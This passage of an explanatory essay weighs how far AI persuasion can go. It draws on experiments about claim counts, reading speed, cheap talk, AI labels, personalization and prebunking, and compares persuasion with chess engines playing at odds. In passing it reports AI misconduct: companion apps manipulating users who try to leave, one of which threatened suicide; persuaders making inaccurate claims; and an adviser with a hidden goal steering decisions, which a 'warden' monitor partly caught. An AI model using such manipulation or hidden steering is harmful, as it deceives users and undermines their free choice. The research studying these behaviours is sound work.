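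The restriction changed both length and speed, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. A listener who waited 92 seconds for each reply spent about ten minutes of the conversation waiting, long enough to think of objections or lose interest. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left listeners less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue against them. Testing long, slow messages and short, fast ones would help separate the effects of length and speed.

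The restricted AI may also have used the wrong approach for short messages. Its instructions to rely on information came from experiments without such a tight limit. With a different approach, an AI system might do better than tie with the debaters in 50 words.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think high throughput helps because it lets the AI make more claims. They used an automated system to extract every fact-checkable claim from the conversations and check it through web searches. The restriction reduced the number of such claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

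Listeners' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points. They rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like, but it was still less persuasive.

The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or AI model. A straight line relating a group's persuasive effect to the logarithm of its average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as close among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. When the researchers compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, leaving out the restricted AI, the remaining difference in persuasive effect was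 small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence is largely correlational. The researchers randomly assigned listeners to persuaders but did not randomly assign the number of claims, and persuaders who made more claims also differed in other ways. Thirteen group averages are also a small sample, and averaging hides most of the variation between listeners. Persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words, which makes it less likely that the number of claims is merely a proxy for length.

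The restricted AI fits the explanation less well. It made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Claims may be less effective when there is little room to explain them, or the debaters may have had some other advantage. With the restricted AI included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

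Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern across eight sets of instructions in the 2025 experiments. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

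If the slope of 0.30 points per claim applied to the 2026 conversations, removing 25 claims would have reduced the persuasive effect by 7.5 points. The restriction actually reduced it by 4.2 points. The models and studies differ, but a smaller loss would be expected if each additional claim adds less than the one before.

Persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The reward model's gain of 2.32 points among open models in 2025 came with only 1.15 extra claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points. The rest of the gain probably came from which replies the reward model chose, so better judgement can help somewhat even when the amount of information hardly changes.

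*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* provides more direct evidence that facts matter. Its randomized experiments about national elections tested the effects of facts and evidence separately from those of personalization, and found that facts were central while personalization was largely dispensable. But they don't establish how much a thirtieth fact adds to the previous 29.

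### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might move the listener a little further. Making more claims might raise the chance that one of them is the argument this listener cares about. Or listeners might simply take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

If a long list works because one claim happens to suit the listener, a more skilful persuader that could identify that claim in advance would need only a sentence, and a narrow channel would be much less of a handicap. But if every claim contributes a little, or if listeners respond to the sheer number of claims, even a persuader that understood the listener perfectly would still need to deliver a lot of text.

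Accuracy seems to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effects (R² of 0.75) less well than the total number of claims did. Listeners were also poor at spotting errors, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. A persuader willing to make false claims could therefore keep going after it had run out of true ones, but it would still have to get the listener to read what it wrote.

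### How fast people read

A rough calculation shows how much of the channel the AI already uses. At 294 words per message and 6.5 turns, it sent about 1,900 words per conversation. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Therefore

reading time = 1,900 / 238 ≈ 8 minutes

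The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Reading would take about eight of them, leaving the listener six minutes, or about 55 seconds per turn, to think and type. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so the reading time could range from about 6 to 11 minutes.

The average listener reads about seven times as fast as a debater who writes 34 words a minute. The AI wrote fast enough to close much of this gap. But writing faster stops helping once the persuader writes as fast as the listener can read.

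The remaining gain can be estimated by assuming that equal percentage increases in the number of claims bring equal gains in persuasion, as the logarithmic fit suggests. Going from 12 claims to 37 was worth 4.2 points, so

further gain = 4.2 × log(new number of claims / 37) / log(37 / 12)

If the listener spent all 14 minutes reading, she could read about 3,300 words. At the AI's usual rate of one claim per 52 words, she would see about 64 claims, and the formula gives a further gain of about 2 points. But she would have no time to reply.

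The persuader could instead fit more claims into the same number of words. The restricted AI made one claim every 29 words or so, nearly twice its usual density. At that density, 14 minutes of reading would contain about 114 claims, again roughly three times as many as before, and would add about 4 points. That estimate is probably too high, since the restricted AI's tightly packed claims seem to have been less persuasive than the debaters' fewer ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a rapid stream of claims could overwhelm people and leave them unable to tell what matters most.

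These estimates extrapolate well beyond the conditions the experiments tested. They also assume that listeners read everything, although people in a paid study may skim. Skimming might even be enough if a long list of arguments persuades merely by looking impressive. Still, the calculation suggests that the advantage with the best experimental support would add only a few more points in a conversation of this length. A much larger improvement would have to come from better choices about what to say, or from a wider channel.

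### Voice and video

Speech usually carries fewer words per minute than text, so switching to it would not usually widen the channel. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, who also cites research that put the ideal speed for dense radio news at 170. An AI system could talk faster. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a comparison of reading and listening rates, notes that people still understand recorded speech well at up to about 275 words a minute. That is only slightly faster than average silent reading, though, and listeners might find conversation at that speed odd.

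Speech would help a human persuader much more than it would help an AI. A debater who types 34 words a minute can probably say at least four times as many, while the AI could no longer present a page of text instantly. If the AI leads in text because it produces words faster, that lead could shrink considerably in a spoken debate. The AI could still recall more facts, but the human would no longer spend most of the conversation typing.

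Speech also carries tone, hesitation and emotion, which may matter more than the number of words. Hackenburg and colleagues say humans might be more or less persuasive in spoken or face-to-face conversations, where rapport and the persuader's standing may count for more. If humans are more persuasive there, the AI's lead over human experts in text would overstate its lead in those conversations.

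AI systems can persuade people by voice. In a small test by Moore and colleagues, 24 people talked to an AI that answered in synthetic speech, and they changed their beliefs more than a control group did. A group of 32 people who used text also changed their beliefs more than the control group. With the standard deviation of 20 points assumed earlier, the difference between two groups of these sizes has a standard error of more than 5 points, so the test can't show whether voice was more persuasive than text. The voice group could also read a transcript during the conversation, so they were not relying on speech alone.

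*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,300 people discussed politics by phone with lifelike AI voices. The researchers randomly gave the AI a male or female voice but kept its instructions the same. The voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasion, although female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. The experiment compared voices with each other rather than speech with text, but it illustrates that a wider channel can carry information that counts against the persuader.

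The evidence on video is better. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two large randomized experiments in which people received political information as video or text. People were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video, but video had only a small advantage in changing their attitudes and what they intended to do.

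Those experiments compared one-way messages, so they don't rule out a larger benefit from a face that responds to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a test in which adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Nobody in these experiments faced an AI that could read their expressions and adjust its own, though people who expect very persuasive AI would care most about that kind of video.

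### More time and more control

A persuader can also convey more by getting more of the listener's time. Someone who spends half an hour a day reading an AI assistant's answers could read about 7,000 words a day, or more than 2.5 million a year. The daily figure is nearly four times as many words as the AI sent in one of the 2026 conversations. Reading speed would then limit the persuader much less, if the effects of separate conversations accumulate.

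A persuader could also widen the channel by controlling what else the listener sees. An assistant that selects someone's news, summarises their messages and answers their searches can influence them without adding anything to what they read, by choosing which true reports reach them first and which objections they never see. The politician in the earlier example could check his AI adviser's claims only against information the AI had already influenced.

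This is the best reply to the chess analogy, because a persuader with such control has far more moves than someone typing to a stranger. Greater skill might achieve things that no single conversation allows. But much of the extra power would come from the access itself. A mediocre adviser who controls everything a politician reads may influence him more than a brilliant one who gets 14 minutes. Results from short text conversations therefore can't set an upper limit on what an AI system with that access could do. If such a system succeeded, its success wouldn't by itself show that it was an exceptionally skilled persuader.

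## Whether the listener can leave or discount the speaker

A listener can usually walk away from a persuader without losing anything and keep the opinion she came with, whereas a chess player who walks away from the board loses the game. Ignoring a friend or relative can have consequences that closing a laptop on a chatbot normally does not. For example, a man who ignores his mother's hint about flowers will face her disappointment at the next visit.

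A listener who stays can still refuse to be persuaded. If she knows that the speaker is skilled and wants something from her, she can give its arguments little weight, however good they sound. A chess player can't discount a strong move this way, because the move changes the position whether or not she trusts her opponent.

### Cheap talk

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of discounting in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They studied cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't check. Suppose a roof needs repairs worth anything from £0 to £10,000, with every amount equally likely. The builder has inspected it and knows the amount. The homeowner decides how much to spend, and she wants to spend exactly what the roof needs. The builder wants her to spend £1,000 more than that, and dislikes her going over his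 target as much as falling short of it by the same amount. The homeowner knows all this except how much the roof needs.

If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would add £1,000 to it. If she subtracted £1,000 to compensate, he would add £2,000. She therefore can't rely on exact figures, but she can rely on a vaguer message. Suppose he only tells her whether the job is "minor" or "major", where

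boundary between minor and major = £5,000 − 2 × extra spending the builder wants = £3,000

If the builder says "minor", she spends £1,500, the middle of the range from £0 to £3,000. If he says "major", she spends £6,500. When the roof needs exactly £3,000, he would like her to spend £4,000. Both £1,500 and £6,500 are £2,500 away from that, so he has no reason to prefer either message. He does better by saying "minor" if the job is smaller and "major" if it is larger, so he tells the truth.

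The more extra spending the builder wants, the lower the boundary above which he calls a job major. If he wants £2,500 extra, the boundary reaches zero, and he would call every job major. The homeowner then learns nothing from him and spends £5,000, the average, whatever he says. The same happens if he simply wants her to spend as much as possible. When their interests are this far opposed, eloquence doesn't help him.

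Persuasion would then have no headroom, however intelligent the persuader. But this depends on the homeowner knowing what the builder wants. If she mistook him for a disinterested expert, she would believe his exact figure and overspend by £1,000 every time, so a clever persuader has much to gain from hiding its interests. The result also covers only cheap talk, meaning claims that she can't check. It doesn't apply if the builder has photographs of rotten beams, or if he can commit himself in advance to what he will reveal, a case that economists call Bayesian persuasion.

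### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander describes an informal version of the same defence in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and found it convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that, in a subject he didn't know well, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, so he went back to believing the experts. Alexander thinks most people are right to distrust arguments in this way, because someone who acted on every argument he couldn't refute would soon get into trouble.

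A small calculation shows why a better speaker deserves less trust. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. An ordinary speaker can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a convincing case from him should raise her confidence to 80%. A brilliant speaker can make one for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones. A convincing case from her should raise the listener's confidence only to

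99 / (99 + 95) ≈ 51%

A speaker who can argue well for any position becomes less persuasive if listeners recognise this skill and discount the speaker's arguments accordingly. However, listeners who ignore brilliant speakers will miss the occasions when those speakers are right.

### How long people stay

People in persuasion experiments don't seem eager to leave. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee and let them stop after two turns, so talking longer lowered their hourly pay. The conversations still averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

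Listeners in the 2026 experiments could also stop after the second turn. Hackenburg and colleagues report that between 3.5% and 5% of those matched with a partner never gave a final rating. This dropout rate differed between groups in two studies, and in both it was lower with the AI than with human persuaders. The AI's long messages evidently did not cause many people to quit.

But these listeners had volunteered for a paid study and may have felt obliged to take part properly. In other experiments, listeners could not leave early. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and those who talked to the AI had to complete at least five exchanges. The volunteers who guarded Yudkowsky's imaginary AI had also agreed to keep talking for at least two hours.

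### Reaching people outside a survey

A persuader in the real world first has to find someone who will listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it:

average effect on everyone approached = share who take part × effect on those who do

A survey experiment first measured acceptance on the question of whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained several weeks later.

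The researchers then advertised for listeners through Meta, the company that owns Facebook. One advertisement offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 typed at least one message and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two. If the conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement was about 0.04 points. Even persuading all 73 would have changed the minds of fewer than one in a hundred of the people who saw it.

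A more skilled persuader might write better advertisements and get a higher response rate than one university did with its two Meta campaigns, on which the researchers spent less than $500.

They also estimated what each method would cost for every vote gained.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect, pp | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
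| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific workers | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Unskippable YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the calculation assumes that it keeps its full effect while the video advertisement keeps 1%. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in a real YouTube advertisement, and 1% was the lowest answer. At the median answer, 14%, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per vote, far less than any of the chatbots.

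The YouTube advertisement also keeps viewers from leaving, because they have to sit through it to reach the video they wanted. A chatbot that people already use has a similar advantage. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company that wanted to influence its chatbot's users would not have to pay anyone to start a conversation, but it would have to bring up a subject they hadn't asked about.

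Because listeners can leave or discount the speaker, skill is less decisive in persuasion than in chess. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is per view.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Leaving may be harder when the software behaves like a friend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with a companion, said it was leaving and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% to 59%. Some expressed hurt, while others hinted at a secret or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service run by a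 public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

Because the users were simulated, those figures measure only what the apps write. To see how people respond, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the same replies, except that the neutral reply was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

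| Companion's reply | Average extra time, seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Is surprised the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

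Hinting that there was more to say kept people longest, and it did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. The cruder tactics also delayed people, but three of them made the app less attractive. Better technique can therefore make listeners slower to leave without causing the resentment that would normally push them to go. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

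However, even the best tactic delayed people's exit by only 82 seconds compared with a neutral goodbye, and the experiment didn't test whether people changed any beliefs during that time. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many seemed to be staying out of politeness.

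People attached to an AI companion may find it much harder to leave. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Sixteen volunteers can't show how common this is, but their relationships were far closer than any a stranger could form in a 15-minute experiment.

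### Whether people discount what an AI tells them

If people discount AI persuaders, a message should persuade them less when they are told an AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

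Support rose by an average of 9.7 points after reading. The AI label reduced the change by 1.0 point compared with the human label (95% interval from a reduction of 2.9 to an increase of 0.8), and made almost no difference compared with no label. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label doesn't explain the result. Older readers reacted about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

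The result was similar in conversation, where the listener has more time to become suspicious. In their survey experiment on college fees, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. The estimated difference in persuasive effect was zero, with enough precision to rule out the AI label reducing the effect by more than about a fifth.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But the experiment measured people's opinions of the arguments rather than changes in their views, and Chen and colleagues note that the two rarely go together. An AI label may therefore lower people's opinion of an argument without making it less likely to change their views.

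These experiments are weak tests of cheap talk because the labels identified the author of a message but not the motive behind it. The homeowner discounts what the builder says only because he profits from a larger job. Gallegos and colleagues also described the AI as an expert, which might have increased trust in it. In a closer test, listeners would learn that someone had instructed the AI to change their minds, and who would benefit if it did.

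### Whether people notice false claims

A listener who can't tell what a speaker wants might still notice that the speaker's claims are unreliable. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check claims from the conversations in their 2025 study, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Telling the newer version of GPT-4o to supply facts made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations predicted to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

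The listeners evidently didn't penalise these speakers much for their errors. In the 2026 conversations, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These listeners lost nothing if they were wrong, though, so they had little reason to check. In the earlier quiz experiment that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, listeners earned money for correct answers, and they followed Claude's right suggestions about twice as often as its wrong ones. People can apparently resist some bad advice when they have a stake in the answer and know something about the subject.

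### When the persuader is also useful

Listeners lose more by leaving or discounting a speaker who is helpful. In the roof example, a homeowner who ignores the builder and spends £5,000 is wrong by £2,500 on average. She knows he wants her to overspend, but if she takes into account whether he calls the job minor or major, her average error falls to £1,450.

Someone can have good reason to keep using an AI assistant even if she knows it is steering her. Suppose it saves her £2,000 worth of time a year but steers her towards purchases that cost her £300 more than she would otherwise have spent. She is £1,700 better off keeping it. The assistant's owner could increase the steering until it cost her nearly £2,000 a year, and she would still have no reason to leave.

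Competition would lower that limit. If a rival assistant offered the same help without the steering, switching might cost her only the equivalent of £50 in trouble. But if her assistant held years of her correspondence and knew her habits, switching might cost her many hundreds of pounds. She would then tolerate much more influence, even though the assistant was no better at persuasion.

Discounting the assistant's advice is also harder, because most of it is good. If 99 recommendations in 100 are honest, a listener who distrusted them all would lose much useful advice, and one who trusted them all would accept the dishonest one. The listener could ask an independent source before any large decision, which would take little time because large decisions are rare. For small purchases, the time spent checking would often outweigh the loss from bad advice.

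## A target that varies and changes

A chess engine can choose its move without knowing who is playing against it. For each move it considers, it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply:

value of a move = lowest expected score among the opponent's possible replies

The engine then plays the move with the highest value. Suppose move A has an expected score of 0.6, while move B wins if the opponent overlooks the one good reply and loses otherwise. The engine values B as if the opponent will find the reply, so B is worth 0 and the engine plays A. B would be better against a beginner who would overlook the reply 80% of the time, since it would score 0.8 on average, but A's expected score is 0.6 against any opponent.

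No message is guaranteed to persuade, because the listener can answer "no" to anything. A persuader that planned for the worst reply would therefore rate every message as worthless. Instead, it has to choose messages based on how this listener, or people like her, will probably respond.

Relying on an opponent's habits is risky because the opponent can change them. The chess website Lichess illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors. Someone who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone. Against an opponent who picks rock half the time and the others a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every time.

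### Winning from a handicap

A persuader is in much the same position as a chess engine that starts without its queen. Every move the engine can make loses against the best replies, so it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, have spent several years making it good at winning such games.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes an early step, a setting called contempt that specifies how much weaker the opponent is than the engine. But the search still assumed that the opponent would reply well. Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) instead explores the opponent's replies normally at first, then freezes how often it tries each one. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while the engine looks further ahead for itself.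 Joshi tested both kinds of search by having the engine play without a queen against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, opponent assumed fallible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computing power eventually made the engine worse, because it found the refutations of its own traps and stopped setting them. Once the search accounted for the opponent's fallibility, more computing power kept helping.

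The developers also trained the network for this kind of game, using training games that started with a knight missing and an opponent that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives results from before and after this training against two grandmasters with nearly identical ratings, David Navara and Awonder Liang. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) adds results from games with a rook missing.

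| Human opponents | Missing piece | Speed | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, before special training | Knight | Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | Knight | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Liang, after special training | Knight | Fast | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
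| Club players and masters in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Hikaru Nakamura lost to Stockfish in 2014 despite having an extra pawn. He later lost to Leela by 9.5 points to 4.5 despite having an extra rook, according to the forum post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that keeping the position tense matters much more in these games than playing the best moves.

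A player can therefore win from a position with no guaranteed win if it knows what mistakes its opponents tend to make. This gives some support to the view that persuasion rewards skill. But people defend better when they have more time. Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters and 2321 in slow games in Jerusalem. The comparison is rough because the opponents were so different, but the Leela Chess Zero project attributes the gap to the quality of human play at the two speeds.

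Leela also doesn't adapt its play to individual opponents. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its online games, notes that it exploits the mistakes of human players in general, and suggests that it could improve by studying a particular player's past games. In chess, a model of the typical human has already been enough for Leela to beat grandmasters after starting a rook down.

### How much it helps to fit the person

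Knowing more about the individual has helped AI persuaders surprisingly little. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) across three methods. Besides the two described earlier, they trained a reward model to choose replies using personal details. No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment.

Other experiments have found larger effects. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they suited the reader's psychological profile. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this finding with the result above and suggest that the two teams may have meant different things by personalization. For example, a message that appeals to an extravert's love of company uses different information from one that answers a voter's stated reasons.

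In a third experiment, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 personal information about some of its debate opponents. Dalmiere and colleagues report a success rate of 64.4% for the personalized version and an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. These appear to be the same result, since raising even odds by 81.2% gives a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. The increase is relative to human persuaders who had no personal information. It therefore combines the effect of personalization with the difference between GPT-4 and a human, and can't be compared directly with the 0.43 points.

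*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from personalization. An AI adviser with a hidden goal tried to steer 120 people in decisions such as whom to hire, and was sometimes given their scores on a personality test and a short knowledge quiz. Personalization changed its success rate by −19, 0, +4 and +20 points in the four kinds of decision, an average of about +1. Such scattered results from so few people are weak evidence either way.

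The small gain in the largest study could mean that the AI was bad at judging which arguments would work on each listener, or that an argument's effect varies little between listeners. The earlier formula for search, *r* × σ × *e*(*n*), covers both cases if σ is now the amount by which an argument's effect on one listener typically differs from its average effect. With ten possible arguments, *e*(*n*) is about 1.5. If σ is 3 points, a gain of 0.43 points means that *r* is only about 0.1, and a persuader that read people perfectly would gain 4.5 points. If σ is 0.3 points, *r* is already close to 1 and there is almost nothing left to gain. The results don't show which is right. The experiment also compared personalized conversations with ordinary ones, in which the AI could already adapt to whatever the listener typed.

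*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how well an AI reads its listener. In its game, a persuader wants the listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals and knows facts about them that the listener lacks. Two of these facts will lead the listener to choose that proposal, but a listener who learns all of them will choose another. The persuader therefore has to work out what the listener knows and wants, then decide which facts to reveal.

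The first listener was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. When the listeners were real people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, though the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see information about the listener.

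An AI can evidently persuade people without being good at working out what a particular person thinks. This may mean that fitting the individual matters less than it seems. Or current systems may lack a skill that future ones could acquire, in which case their results are weak evidence about the limits of persuasion. The rational program supports the second possibility, because general eloquence had no effect on it as a listener.

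Akbulut and colleagues tested one model on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, and found that its results differed significantly between subjects and between countries. A persuader that had perfected its approach on British voters might therefore have to relearn part of it for Indian investors. The study also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded.

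### Listeners who learn

People get better with practice at playing a chess engine that starts at a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its human opponents without a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. He had a losing record on his first day, and said that many earlier games against a related version of Leela had helped him.

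Listeners may learn about persuaders in a similar way. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. Some examples involve manipulation, and the tutorial shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

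The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific in December 2025 and analysed 274 of them. They randomly assigned 141 to the tutorial and 133 to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then met an AI persuader in one of three situations:

- a request for a donation to Save the Children;
- an attempt to get money by any means, for no stated cause;
- a hotel booking in which the AI promoted certain hotels as "featured".

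The researchers counted persuasion as successful if the person paid or chose the promoted hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of success by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, *p* = .045). If the AI persuaded 50% of the people who saw the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who took the tutorial. If it persuaded 20% of the video group, it would persuade about 13% of the tutorial group.

That is a large effect for one short lesson, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be very small. The persuasion followed within the same session, so the study did not test how long the resistance lasts.

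It is also unclear whether people became better at telling good requests from bad ones. Success rates were lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 against $61), which suggests some discernment. But each of the six groups had only about 46 people, and not all of them paid.

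Inoculation, also known as prebunking, is a related approach that exposes people to mild examples of manipulation in advance, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Fan and colleagues cite several studies from 2019 to 2021, by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others, in which games helped people identify manipulative techniques. Those games teach players to recognise suspicious content, whereas LLMimic teaches them about the system that produces it. Recognising a technique may not be enough to resist it, and this skill offers less protection against an AI that persuades mainly by supplying many facts.

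Skill at persuasion is harder to accumulate than skill at chess because the people being persuaded learn. A chess opening that was sound in 1990 is still sound unless someone has refuted it, but a sales technique can stop working because customers have seen it before. Persuaders can learn too. A company can update every copy of its AI model at once, while people have to learn one by one or hear about a trick from each other. Nobody has measured which side would learn faster.

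### When others answer back

Most persuasion experiments give each listener one persuader, whereas in an election rival campaigns address the same voters. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each chatbot moved some of the other side's voters towards its candidate, but no participant talked to both chatbots.

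If opposing effects simply cancelled, a persuader who could move a listener 14 points alone would move them only 6 against a rival who could move them 8 the other way. Competition would then make persuasion more like chess in one respect, because only the persuaders' relative skill would matter.

These effects may not fully cancel out. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) put competing legal arguments to language models acting as judges. It suggests that a judge that hears only one side can be swayed without being able to evaluate the argument, whereas a judge that hears both has to recognise the better argument before that argument can win. This explanation is a hypothesis about models, but if it also holds for people, greater skill would help less with listeners who can't tell which argument is better.

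Wachowiak and colleagues came closer to testing rivalry on people. For some participants, a second AI system read the conversation with the scheming adviser and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation. This "warden" couldn't block messages or see the adviser's hidden goal. The adviser achieved its goal in 65.4% of cases without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, from the same company, so a listener may not need help from a model as capable as the persuader.

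One drawback was that the warden reduced an honest adviser's success by 8.6 points, partly because it treated ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. The decisions also had fairly clear right answers that a warden could point to, such as avoiding a fund that paid the adviser a high fee. It would have less to point to in an argument about immigration or taxes. The warden also only gave warnings, whereas a true rival would have its own goal and might mislead the listener too.

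### The weakness found in Go programs

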